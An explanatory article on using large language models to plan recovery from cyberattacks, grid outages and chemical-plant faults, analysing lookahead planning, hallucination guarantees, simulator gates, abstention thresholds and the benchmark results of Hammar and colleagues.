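# Large language models as decision makers in incident response for power, industrial and computer networks

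## What a recovery decision is and how a simulation can check it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained to continue text. Researchers have begun testing whether they can help decide how to bring a damaged or attacked system back into service. These systems include computer networks and cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes, such as power grids and chemical plants, that computers measure and control. An incident is a cyberattack, equipment fault or outage that takes a system out of its normal or secure state, and a recovery action is a command or procedure meant to restore that state. In a typical design, the LLM reads logs, alarms or plant data and proposes several recovery actions, and a further step predicts the result of each before any is carried out on the real system. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, recorded logs and small testbeds.

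### Eighteen minutes at a chemical plant

On November 12, 2024, operators at a caramel-coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, were making a routine batch in Reactor 6. A controller held the pressure at 12 pounds per square inch (psi) by opening and closing a vent valve. At 2:39 p.m. the valve closed without a command. A minute later the controller signaled it to open fully, but it stayed shut. Steam kept heating the vessel for about eight minutes because the temperature had not reached its target. Then cooling water came on, but it slowed the rise only for a while. At 2:54 the pressure reached 75 psi, the most the vessel was rated for, and the emergency relief line opened but could not keep up. At 2:57 the reactor burst. The explosion killed two employees and seriously injured three others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour /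 D.D. Williamson* (2026) reconstructs the sequence.

The operators could watch the pressure and temperature from the control room, but the plant collected no data on the valve's actual position. They could add cooling, look for the cause, send someone to the valve, or give up on the batch and leave. They tried the cooling system first. At 2:53 a maintenance technician tried the valve with a wrench, could not move it, and went back to the control room, 40 feet from the reactor. The plant's written procedure required staff to pull the fire alarm and evacuate if they could not control the reaction and the pressure approached its limit. Nobody did, and the technician was one of the two people who died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that an alarm when the pressure reached 75 psi would have left about three and a half minutes to get out.

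At worst, evacuating early would have meant losing a batch of coloring and any remaining chance of freeing the valve. Staying led to two deaths. The explosion also did some $40 million in damage to the plant and its neighbors, which an evacuation would not have prevented. Operators can have even less time to decide. At T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in 2007, a reactor's cooling failed, probably because of a blocked pipe or a faulty valve, and the vessel exploded about ten minutes after operators first reported the problem. The explosion killed four people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009).

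Ten or eighteen minutes is very little time for a person to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, but it is plenty for software that needs seconds per decision. This speed is part of the appeal of automated help, though it does not guarantee that the decisions would be right.

### Attacks, faults and outages

The Louisville fault was physical. In control engineering, keeping a process safe while a fault persists is called fault-tolerant control. The recovery action often does not repair anything. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a reactor whose cooling valve sticks nearly closed, and asked an LLM for new temperature, liquid level and inflow targets that would let the reactor keep running with the remaining cooling.

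Recovery from a cyberattack on a computer network is a different job, mainly because there is an opponent who hides and may still be active. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, divide it into six stages:

- containment, which stops the attack from spreading;
- assessment of its scope and severity;
- preservation of forensic evidence;
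- eviction of the attacker;
- hardening, so that the same attack cannot recur;
- restoration of services and user access.

In one of their examples, ransomware has infected a Windows server. The reference response is to disconnect the server, search the network for other infected machines, copy the disk, wipe it, upgrade the operating system and restore the data from a backup. The order matters because wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the evidence. The time scales also vary more than in a reactor. Hammar and colleagues cite a study in which organizations took 73 days on average to respond and recover, but ransomware can encrypt systems or spread within minutes.

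Tests of this first, network-only kind of recovery often include no physical process. In their main evaluation, Hammar and colleagues gave LLMs the logs of 25 recorded incidents and five false alarms, then compared the proposed actions with reference answers. A good score on such a test is evidence that an LLM can read logs and order security tasks, but it is very little evidence about how the LLM's decisions would affect pumps and voltages in a plant or grid.

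Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, study how to restore power after an outage on distribution feeders, the local lines that carry electricity to customers. Their system can reconnect a customer load, repair a failed line section, close a normally open switch to create another path, or start a local generator. The aim is to restore as much load as possible, with extra weight on critical loads. The problem has no opponent, but it is difficult because each reconnection draws current through lines that may already be near their limits, and an early choice can make later ones possible or impossible. An attack on a utility could produce all three problems at once, but these studies treat them separately.

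### State, action, cost and what the operator cannot see

Researchers describe these problems in the same few terms. The state is the set of facts about the system that affect what happens next, such as which servers the attacker controls, how hot the reactor is, or which lines carry power. An action changes the state, and the rule for how it changes is the transition. Because outcomes are uncertain, the transition is usually a set of probabilities. For example, isolating a server might stop an attack nine times in ten. The cost is whatever the planner wants to keep small, such as minutes of downtime or the number of customers without power.

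An operator rarely sees the whole state, a problem called partial observation. At Louisville, the pressure reading was an observation, but the valve's position was part of the state that nobody could observe directly. Rising pressure behind a valve that should be open could mean that the valve is stuck or that the pipe beyond it is blocked, and using a wrench on the valve helps only if the valve is stuck. A planner can handle this uncertainty by keeping a belief, which assigns a probability to each state consistent with the observations (for instance, 80% stuck valve and 20% blocked pipe), and updating it as new readings arrive.

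*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) models network recovery as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state records whether each machine is safe or compromised and which of the six recovery stages it has completed. The observations are log files and intrusion alerts. The cost is mostly time, which ranges from a few seconds for isolating a machine to several hours for forensic work, plus a penalty for leaving important machines waiting.

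People choose what the state and the cost include, and that choice affects which actions score well. If the cost measured only recovery time, skipping the disk copy would score better because it is faster. Gao and colleagues, like Hammar and colleagues before them, avoid this by making preserved evidence one of the conditions for a full recovery.

### Looking ahead before acting

Lookahead means predicting the consequences of candidate actions before choosing one. Suppose malware has infected a company's order server. The operator can restore the server from last night's backup, which takes 10 minutes, or disconnect it and copy its disk, which takes 20. An operator who compares only this first step would choose the backup because it is faster.

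After disconnecting the server, the operator still has to clean it, change the passwords and restore the data, which takes another 30 minutes and brings the total to 50. Restoring the backup first gets the server running in 10 minutes, but the attacker's stolen password still works, and the operator puts the chance of reinfection at 70%. If that happens, the operator must do the whole 50-minute job and spend another 20 minutes on a second machine that the malware has reached in the meantime. The expected recovery time is therefore 10 + 0.7 × 70 = 59 minutes for restoring first, against 50 for disconnecting first.

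Computers usually estimate such averages with rollouts, which are simulated sequences of actions and states run forward from a candidate action. Of ten rollouts that begin with the backup, about seven would end at 80 minutes and three at 10, which again averages 59. Real problems have far more branches, so planners sample some of them and stop after a set number of steps. In this example, stopping after the first step would have made the backup look better.

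The ranking also depends heavily on the assumed 70% chance of reinfection. If the true chance were below about 57%, restoring first would be better. A planner can calculate correctly and still pick the wrong action because its assumptions about the attacker are wrong.

Partly for that reason, many planners carry out only the first step of the winning plan and then plan again, a method engineers call receding-horizon planning. Suppose the operator disconnects the server and copies the disk, and the copy shows that the malware reached the payroll server an hour ago. The remaining steps were planned for one infected machine, so the operator runs the lookahead again from the new situation. Chowdhury and Li's restoration system also simulates plans several steps long, executes one action, updates the state of the grid and starts over.

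Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast only if the first step leaves room to change course. A new plan cannot restore a wiped disk, for example. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that an AI agent which repeatedly observes, reasons and acts can accumulate errors from one round to the next, and that some of its actions may be irreversible.

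### Playbooks, optimization and reinforcement learning

Operators had decision aids long before LLMs. The simplest is the playbook, a written set of rules that gives a sequence of actions for each type of incident. Experts must write playbooks and keep revising them as systems and threats change, and Hammar and colleagues note that the instructions are often too vague to execute directly. Someone must also recognize when to apply them. The Louisville evacuation rule was clear and, on that day, correct, but the plant had no alarm for the pressure limit, and key employees did not know the limit or what they had to do when the reactor passed it.

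Optimization replaces the written rule with a calculation. Engineers describe the system, its limits and the goal mathematically, and a solver searches for the best plan. This is rigorous when the equations represent the system well. Chowdhury and Li object that most optimization methods need detailed modeling assumptions, can become slow when an outage is large, and give operators little explanation of why one plan is better than another.

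In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions many times and collecting rewards for good results. It needs a carefully designed reward and a simulator, since nobody wants it to practice on a live plant. Vyas and colleagues add that, in process plants, learning takes a great many trials and a policy trained on one system often transfers poorly to another. Simulators for network security tend to be narrow. CAGE-2, a standard benchmark, covers only about 20 attacker and defender actions.

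LLMs looked like a way around several of these obstacles. They can read raw logs and manuals, propose actions that nobody listed in advance, and work without training on the particular incident. Hammar and colleagues compared their LLM planner with a popular reinforcement learning method on two simulated intrusions and found similar recovery times. The LLM planner avoided the 10 to 20 minutes of training that the other method needed for each incident, but it used more computing at decision time. Vyas and colleagues also value an LLM's ability to weigh several interacting targets and to give its reasons in words that an operator can review.

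Some of these advantages shrink when safety matters. Chowdhury and Li require their LLMs to choose actions from a list that ordinary software computes at each step. Vyas and colleagues limit the LLM to commands that the plant's records allow. Both groups still need a good simulator. In these designs, the LLM takes over some of the planning and explaining but does not replace the older tools.

### Where the prediction comes from

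A lookahead depends on the quality of its predictions, which can come from the LLM itself. Hammar and colleagues have one model propose several actions, predict how recovery would unfold after each, and pick the action with the shortest predicted recovery. This needs no simulator, so it can be used on networks that nobody has modeled. However, the same model errors can affect both the proposals and the checks. If the model has wrongly learned that a patch removes an intruder, it will propose the patch and then predict that it works. Hammar and colleagues call the filtering "inherently imperfect" for this reason and recommend human validation in most cases.

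A physics simulator computes its results independently of the LLM, so persuasive text cannot change them. For a chemical reactor, it tracks mass and energy. For a grid, it runs a power flow, which calculates line flows from a given pattern of generation and demand. The full version, AC power flow, also calculates voltages, while DC power flow, a simpler linear version, leaves them out. Engineers have to build the model and keep it accurate as equipment ages and breaks. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can validate actions only against faults that someone has modeled beforehand.

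Computer networks have no comparable set of equations, but engineers can build an emulated copy that runs the same kinds of machines, services and settings as the original. A planner can then execute a command on the copy and watch what happens. Gao and colleagues use such a copy as part of a digital twin, a virtual replica of a particular system. They also use the twin for a looser kind of simulation, based on a map of likely attack steps and their probabilities. This simulation is quick and helps decide which server to recover first, while the emulation tests the actual commands. Emulation catches errors that an abstract model would miss, such as a command that fails because the software is missing. It takes longer because each failed test means generating another action and resetting the copy, and planners can't tell from a successful test what a real attacker will do next.

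### A valid command can still be unsafe

It is easy to check that an LLM's output has the right format, meaning that the command exists, the valve number is real and the value falls in the permitted range. But an action can pass these checks and still be unsafe. If a line can carry 100 amperes and now carries 80, reconnecting a neighborhood that draws another 30 would overload the line by 10%, even if the command is correctly written and the neighborhood is on the list of loads waiting for power.

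Chowdhury and Li's software first lists the actions that make sense given the layout of the grid, so that an LLM cannot close a switch that is already closed. It then applies each proposed plan to a copy of the grid model and runs an AC power flow calculation. If the calculation finds no solution, or if any voltage or line loading falls outside its limits, the software treats the action as infeasible and restores the model to its previous state.

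LLMs need this outside check because of how they learn. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training that rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, which makes plausible text likely but does not enforce the laws of electric circuits. An LLM presents correct and invented voltages in the same confident format, so an operator cannot tell them apart without running the calculation again. Rojas and colleagues therefore propose that a trusted solver, never the LLM, should compute every number, and that a check outside the LLM, called a gate, should release a result only if it satisfies stated limits.

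A gate can still pass a dangerous action if its simulator leaves something out. The controller's signal to open the vent valve at Louisville was valid and would have been right for a working valve. A simulator that assumed the valve opened would have predicted falling pressure. More fundamentally, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the staff did not know how the sugar could react. In laboratory tests after the explosion, the ingredients in Reactor 6 began their most violent reaction at 243°F, well below the batch's normal target of 300°F. The site had learned of a similar hazard in another product in 2012 but had since lost that knowledge. A simulator built from what the plant understood in 2024 would probably have left out the reaction, and a gate relying on it might well have approved several more minutes of troubleshooting.

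## A small model that predicts the results of its own actions

Hammar and colleagues built a planner in which a single LLM both proposes recovery actions and predicts their results, so it needs no simulator. The LLM is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while the full model has 671 billion. An organization can run it on its own graphics processors, so it does not have to send security logs to an outside company.

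To keep the model from approving its own mistakes, Hammar and colleagues use extra training, a lookup of current threat information and a lookahead. They also prove two results about when the lookahead can be trusted, but their model probably does not meet the strict conditions. The lookahead still helped a good deal in their tests.

### Training and retrieval

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one particular job. Hammar and colleagues used 68,000 examples, each containing an incident description, a task, the correct answer and the reasoning behind it. Some tasks are to choose the next recovery action. Others are to assess how far the recovery has got, such as whether the attack is contained or the evidence is safe. The planner later relies on the model to predict how far the recovery would get after actions nobody has taken yet.

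The researchers produced only 500 of the examples by attacking a virtual network of 64 machines that they had built. They ran scripts that scanned the network, guessed passwords and exploited known software flaws, and recorded the alerts. They then gave these examples to two larger LLMs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which wrote the rest. More than 99% of the dataset is synthetic, although Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* calls it "68,000 historical incidents". Any mistake the larger models made about security could therefore have entered both the example actions and the example predictions.

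Hammar and colleagues tested the model on 500 incidents kept out of training, both before and after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, it nearly always chose the right type of action, such as containment or eviction. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong answers and has a maximum of 1, from 0.93 to 0.97. The share of actions that matched the reference answer rose much more, from 16% to 89%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the style of the actions in the dataset. This could also have helped it in later tests if the reference answers there were in a similar style.

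Training data also goes out of date, so before planning, the system picks out identifiers from the logs, such as machine names and the catalog numbers of known software flaws. It looks them up in Open Threat Exchange, a shared collection of threat reports, and adds what it finds to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Hammar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2021-44228, a flaw made public in 2021. A model with training data up to 2020 might only suggest isolating the affected machine, but with the retrieved text it can suggest fixes for that flaw.

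### Six numbers for the state of a recovery

The planner represents the state of a recovery with six numbers, one for each stage from containment to restoration. Each number runs from 0 (no progress) to 1 (finished), so every recovery starts with all six at 0 and ends with all six at 1. Blocking some of the suspicious traffic might bring containment to 0.5. Hammar and colleagues allowed only 0 or 1 in their preprint, and the sample prompt in the published paper still describes each stage as true or false. Partial progress may therefore matter more in the theory than in the software they tested.

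A single action can finish more than one stage. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests, filtering the traffic both contains the attack and shuts the attacker out. Removing an intruder who has spread quietly through a network usually takes several actions.

The recovery time T is the sum of the actions' durations. In a four-action example from Hammar and colleagues, assessing and containing the attack takes 1 minute, copying disks takes 120, evicting the attacker and hardening the system takes 25, and restoring services takes 5, so T is 151 minutes. When teams work in parallel, the planner can treat their work as one combined action and count only its longest part. During the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service, containment took about 8 hours, patching about 5 days and restoring services about a week. Different groups did this work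 at the same time, so recovery took about one week instead of nearly two.

The planner also needs the expected time still to go from a given state s, written J(s). This is the average remaining recovery time if the LLM keeps choosing the actions. Hammar and colleagues use it to define a hallucinated action as one that leaves the expected remaining time unchanged:

J(s now) − expected J(s after the action) = 0

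The definition of hallucination here concerns only the effect of an action, whereas in everyday use a hallucination is a false statement by an LLM. Patching a flaw that the server does not have is a hallucinated action, even if the LLM describes the patch accurately.

### How the planner chooses

Nobody can calculate J exactly during an incident, because it depends on what the attacker will do. The planner uses the LLM's predictions instead:

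1. It starts from a predicted state of six zeros.
2. It asks the LLM for N candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, the LLM predicts the next state, proposes a further action, predicts the state after that, and continues until all six numbers reach 1. This makes one rollout, and the planner adds up the costs of its actions.
4. The planner runs M rollouts for each candidate and averages their costs.
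5. It adds the candidate with the lowest average to the plan, asks the LLM to predict the resulting state, and returns to step 2. It stops when it predicts six ones.

Suppose the candidate actions are patching a program that the infected server does not run, searching the network for other infected machines, and copying the server's disk. The search and the copy each finish a stage, and the LLM predicts that recovery will take three actions in total if it starts with either of them. The patch finishes no stage, so three actions would still remain after it, for a total of four. The planner therefore picks the search or the copy.

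This works only if the LLM predicts that the patch will achieve nothing. Since every state after the first is a prediction, the finished plan contains no feedback from the real network. If the search finds a second infected server, an operator has to run the planner again with the new logs.

The method also needs a lot of computing. Hammar and colleagues used three candidates and three rollouts for each. A recovery of six actions then requires roughly 100 calls to the LLM for the first decision and 350 for the whole plan. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) used a similar planner with the same settings, which took 20 minutes on average to produce a plan of five actions on one graphics processor. Running the rollouts on several processors at once would shorten this. Twenty minutes matters little in a recovery that lasts weeks, but ransomware can spread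 faster than that, so an operator would probably want to disconnect an infected machine without waiting for the plan. In their work on digital twins, Gao and colleagues add that calling an LLM repeatedly is unreliable and limits how far ahead a planner can look.

### How accurate the predictions must be

Proposition 1 in the paper by Hammar and colleagues gives a condition under which the lookahead is certain to reject hallucinated actions. It assumes that at least one candidate is not hallucinated, that the planner runs enough rollouts for its averages to be accurate, and that the true and predicted recovery times are finite. The planner will then choose a non-hallucinated action if

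δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

δ (delta) is the smallest cut in remaining recovery time that any non-hallucinated action brings. ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery time from any unfinished state, and ‖J̃‖ is the longest that the LLM predicts. η (eta) is an upper bound on the LLM's prediction error for any action in any state. That error is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the probability the LLM gives the state and its true probability. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for one that gives no probability to any state that can occur.

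Suppose every useful action saves at least one step, so that δ = 1, and both recovery times are 6 steps. The right-hand side is then 2 × η × 6 × 7 = 84η, so η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. If an action is certain to contain the attack and the LLM gives it a 99% chance, the prediction is off by 0.01 for success and 0.01 for failure, and the total of 0.02 is above the limit. The LLM would have to give the true outcome a probability of more than 99.4% for every action in every state.

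The condition is strict because small errors add up over a rollout. In the proof, an η of 1/84 means that the predicted recovery time for each candidate can be wrong by up to half a step. A useless action could then look half a step better than it is and a useful one half a step worse, which would cancel the one-step difference between them. Longer recoveries require a smaller η. If both recovery times were 13.46 steps, the average in the tests described below, η would have to stay below about 0.0026.

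Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that δ and η will probably be unknown in practice. They describe a way to estimate both from past incidents but report no values for their own model. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a model of the same size on 50,000 state-prediction examples from the same dataset. It predicted the next state exactly in 98% of test cases. If it were wrong 2% of the time about a particular action whose outcome is certain, η would be about 0.04, more than three times the limit in the six-step example. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because η is a worst case on a real network and the 98% is an average over mostly synthetic examples that resemble the training data.

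A planner that fails the condition may still reject most of the useless actions, but this has to be tested because the proof does not apply.

### When every candidate is useless

Lookahead cannot help if all the candidates are hallucinated. To work out how likely this is, Hammar and colleagues start with h, the probability that a single action from the LLM is hallucinated. Someone can estimate h by drawing L actions from the model and checking how many are hallucinated. Call that share h̄. By Proposition 2, the true probability is unlikely to be much higher than the estimate:

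P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Here ε (epsilon) is a margin of error. Hammar and colleagues checked L = 30 actions and wanted 99% confidence, so the right-hand side has to equal 0.01. Solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 100 / 60), or about 0.28. If 3 of the 30 actions were hallucinated, the estimate would be 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 38%. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points would require checking about 920 actions.

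If the N candidates that the planner draws fail independently, the chance that all of them are hallucinated is h^N. With h at its upper limit of 38% and three candidates, this is about 5%, and each further candidate cuts it by more than half. On this basis, Hammar and colleagues say that extra planning time can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, provided that the conditions of Proposition 1 also hold.

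But there is good reason to doubt that the candidates fail independently, because they come from the same model reading the same logs. The LLM picks its words partly at random each time, so the draws for any one incident are independent in a narrow sense, but h differs from one incident to the next. Suppose the LLM hallucinates 5% of its actions on half of all incidents and 35% on the other half, which averages 20%. Cubing the average gives a 0.8% chance that three candidates all fail, but the real figure is the average of 0.05³ and 0.35³, which is about 2.2%. Extra candidates help least on the incidents that the model handles worst. In an extreme case, the LLM might misread one incident in five so badly that every action it proposes is useless, and then all the candidates would fail 20% of the time, however many it generated.

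Hammar and colleagues also measured how often the complete planner chose a hallucinated action with one to four candidates. The rate stayed below the theoretical limit, but the limit includes a margin of 0.28, which made this an easy test to pass. In the preprint, they pointed out that the limit fell exponentially with the number of candidates, while the measured rate fell roughly linearly. They took this as a sign that the conditions of Proposition 1 were "not fully satisfied" and suggested that three rollouts per candidate were too few. For the published version they also tried ten, and the hallucination rate fell. Candidates that tend to fail together could also slow the decline, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

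### Results on 25 incidents

The main test used the 25 recorded incidents and five false alarms, with logs from four public datasets. Researchers had made these logs by carrying out real kinds of attack under controlled conditions, including ransomware on Windows XP servers, denial-of-service attacks and break-ins to Linux machines. The planner never ran a command on these systems. Hammar and colleagues compared its proposed actions with reference plans they had written by hand from attack timelines and other records. They explain this in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), a follow-up in which the planner declines to act when its predictions disagree too much.

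This test measures recovery time in actions rather than minutes. Each action adds 1, or 2 if it includes unnecessary steps. The reference plan for the ransomware example has six actions, so the best possible score on it is 6. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the full method, three larger LLMs, and the method with one part removed.

| System | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
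|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.46 | 8.40% | 3.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.12% | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 11.99% | 4.48% |
| o3 | 17.28 | 12.26% | 4.21% |
| Method without retrieval | 14.68 | 9.58% | 4.13% |
| Method without planning | 20.87 | 15.91% | 7.75% |
| Method without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 20.48% | 12.64% |

The small model's recoveries were 17% shorter than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22% shorter than those of o3. Its recoveries failed 3.00% of the time, against 3.30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence that the method fails less often. All three models it was compared with date from 2025, and both follow-up papers from February 2026 used the same three, so the results don't show how the method compares with current models.

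The lead also varied between datasets. On denial-of-service and web attacks, o3 was marginally faster, at 12.71 against 12.78. On the Windows XP incidents, DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the small model, at 14.39 against 14.22. The small model did best on a dataset of Linux server attacks that Hammar had helped to create, scoring 12.41 against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.71. That dataset includes SambaCry and Shellshock, software flaws that the researchers had also exploited to make their original 500 training examples. This may have given the model some advantage, but it does not explain the whole lead, because without that dataset the small model's recoveries would still be about 14% shorter than Gemini's.

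### What each part contributes

The lower rows of the table come from an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much worse it gets. Removing retrieval made only a modest difference, but removing the lookahead raised the recovery time from 13.46 to 20.87 and more than doubled the failure rate. This is the best evidence that a model can usefully check its own proposals, even when its predictions are not accurate enough for the proof to apply.

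Without lookahead, the small model was slower than all three larger models. Hammar and colleagues did not test the larger models with the same lookahead, which might have improved their scores too. The results are therefore stronger evidence for lookahead than for small models. A company that must keep its logs private could still prefer the small model.

Removing fine-tuning hurt performance the most, but the reason is less clear. The LLM makes both the proposals and the predictions, so removing fine-tuning weakens both. Part of the difference may also come from writing style. On the held-out examples, fine-tuning barely changed which types of action the model chose, but made it much better at matching the reference answers. Running the proposed commands on a copy of the network would show how much of the gain is real, because a plan's wording would not affect whether its commands worked.

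Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, matched the LLM planner's recovery times on two simulated intrusions. Their failure rates were also similar, but the planner took fewer ineffective actions on the CAGE-2 benchmark. For that benchmark, the researchers excluded actions that set up decoys for the attacker, because decoys are used to prevent attacks rather than recover from them. The planner performed about as well as PPO without training on these incidents, which suggests that its security knowledge carries over to new ones, although two simulations are a small sample.

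### Damage and setbacks

In the main test, disconnecting a cable and wiping a hard drive each count as one step. The score does not reflect how many people lose a service or whether anyone can undo the action. For example, if an attacker has reached one server in a hospital, cutting the whole hospital off from the internet might contain the attack in one step, while finding and isolating the infected server takes two. If the two plans are otherwise equal, cutting off the hospital scores better.

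The prompt tells the LLM to avoid unnecessary disruption, which may make it less likely to suggest the shutdown. But if the LLM does suggest it, the planner compares it with the other candidates only on predicted recovery time. Hammar and colleagues note that an organization can replace the step count with time estimates and add penalties for risk or lost service, and they list other measures of performance as future work. Time estimates alone would not solve the problem, because a harmful action such as wiping the wrong drive can be quick.

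The follow-up by Gao and colleagues also leaves setbacks out of its predictions. Their prompt includes the rule that a stage can change from unfinished to finished but never back. A rollout under this rule cannot include a server being reinfected after the operator restores it. In the earlier order-server example, the 70% chance of reinfection was the reason to disconnect the server first. A planner that cannot represent reinfection would miss that reason and might well restore the backup straight away.

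The definition of a hallucinated action has a related gap, because it covers only actions that leave the expected remaining time unchanged. Suppose an action raises this time from 5 steps to 8, perhaps by shutting down a machine that the recovery team needs. The improvement is −3 rather than 0, so this harmful action does not count as hallucinated. Taken literally, the definition also undermines Proposition 1, which requires δ, the smallest improvement from any non-hallucinated action, to exceed a quantity that is zero or more. Here δ would be −3, so the condition could not hold. Hammar and colleagues state that δ is positive, so they seem to assume that every action either helps or does nothing.

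In the follow-up, Hammar and colleagues changed this to count an action as hallucinated if it fails to reduce the expected remaining recovery time, which includes actions that increase it. With this definition, the reasoning behind Proposition 1 covers harmful actions too, because their true recovery times are even further from those of useful ones. It still doesn't cover harm that leaves the recovery time unchanged, such as deleting customer records that aren't needed to restart the service.

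### Who checks the plan

Hammar and colleagues advise that people should validate most of the planner's actions. They describe the method as decision support and call human oversight "necessary for critical decisions". Kim Hammar told Help Net Security that operators should check the suggestions against the available evidence, and that fully autonomous incident response was unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much. Hammar also expected the method to help only in the early stages of highly novel or sophisticated attacks.

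This advice limits how much work the planner can save. In the preprint, Hammar and colleagues wrote that having an operator judge whether each action is hallucinated "defeats the purpose of using an LLM in the first place". They dropped this remark from the published version, but the difficulty remains. Checking a plan should still take less effort than writing one, particularly since the planner's output is two or three pages long and a conventional playbook can exceed 40. Hammar's example of a good use is an on-call operator paged at 2 a.m. about a possible attack. That operator would have to spot a useless or harmful step quickly, with incomplete evidence, in a plan that reads well. The researchers left trials with working security teams to future work, so nobody knows how often operators would catch such a step.

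## Declining to act when predictions disagree, and revising a wrong guess about the attack

The planner in the previous section always recommends an action, even if its LLM has misread the incident. Two papers from February 2026 try to catch such mistakes. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning*, Hammar and colleagues make the planner decline to act and ask for feedback when its predictions disagree. Gao and colleagues, in their work on in-context response, have the LLM guess what kind of attack is under way, predict the alerts that attack should cause, and change the guess if different alerts arrive.

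Disagreement between an LLM's predictions is a useful warning only if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its predictions agree and there is no warning. The method that declines to act when predictions disagree depends heavily on this variation, while the method that revises a wrong guess about the attack can also use evidence from the network.

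### Measuring disagreement

As before, the LLM proposes N candidate actions and predicts how many steps would remain after each one. Hammar and colleagues call these predictions T₁ to T_N, and define the consistency of the set as

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

T̄ is the average prediction. The score λ (lambda) is 1 if all the predictions are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out, with β (beta) controlling how quickly it falls. If λ is at or below a threshold γ (gamma), the planner abstains and recommends nothing yet. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. In the experiments, N was 3, β was 0.9 and γ was 0.9.

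This threshold is very strict. In one example from the paper, the LLM predicts that 10 steps will remain after isolating a database server, 12 after blocking an address and 11 after updating the firewall. Hammar and colleagues describe these estimates as "similar", but the score is only 0.55, so the planner they tested would abstain. Three predictions can score above 0.9 only if they differ by at most about 0.84 of a step, so whole-number predictions have to be identical.

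That conflicts with the purpose of lookahead, which is to find differences between candidates. In the earlier example of an infected server, the LLM correctly predicted two remaining actions after either useful step and three after the irrelevant patch. Under the new rule, predictions of 2, 2 and 3 score 0.82, so the planner abstains even though every prediction is correct. If the LLM instead proposes three useless patches and wrongly predicts that each will leave two actions remaining, the score is 1 and the planner accepts one of them.

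Hammar and colleagues note that other consistency measures would fit the same framework. For example, comparing several predictions about the same action would measure the LLM's uncertainty without penalizing real differences between actions.

### Asking for feedback and trying again

The planner builds its plan one action at a time:

1. The LLM proposes three candidates and predicts the remaining time after each.
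2. If their consistency is above the threshold, the planner adds the best candidate to the plan and moves on to the next action.
3. If not, the planner gets feedback on the action it would have chosen. This could come from a security expert or from running the action in a digital twin.
4. The planner adds the feedback to the prompt and returns to the first step.

In-context learning, which is learning from text in the prompt, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The process ends when the LLM judges the recovery complete, and an operator then receives the plan.

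A higher threshold stops more of the wrong actions, but also more of the useful ones. Suppose the planner makes 100 decisions, and its preferred action is hallucinated in 20 and useful in the other 80. The invented numbers in the table show what two thresholds might do.

| Threshold | Hallucinated actions accepted | Useful actions accepted | Abstentions | Share of accepted actions that are hallucinated |
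|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 22 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 51 | 2.0% |

Raising the threshold prevents five wrong actions but adds 29 requests for feedback, 24 of them about actions that were fine. This is worthwhile if feedback comes from a quick automated test, but may not be if every request means waiting for an expert while ransomware spreads.

### What the risk guarantee covers

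To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues prompted the LLM with example incidents and checked its choices by hand until they had 100 hallucinated actions. They wanted a threshold that would let through at most 5% of such actions. Their formula sets it at the 96th lowest of the 100 consistency scores, so at most four of the actions score higher.

Proposition 1 in the paper extends this to new cases. If a new hallucinated choice comes from the same distribution as the other 100, its score is equally likely to land in any of 101 places in the ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the planner accepts the choice with a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%. The proof assumes nothing about how the LLM works, but it does require the cases to be independent and the new incident to resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of attack. A lower limit requires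 more examples. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 hallucinated choices, because with fewer the rule always abstains.

The 5% figure is the chance that the planner accepts a hallucinated choice. An operator wants to know how likely an accepted action is to be hallucinated, which is 2% in the table at the higher threshold. But if 60 of the LLM's 100 choices were hallucinated, the same rule would accept 3 of them and 24 of the 40 useful ones, so 11% of the accepted actions would be hallucinated.

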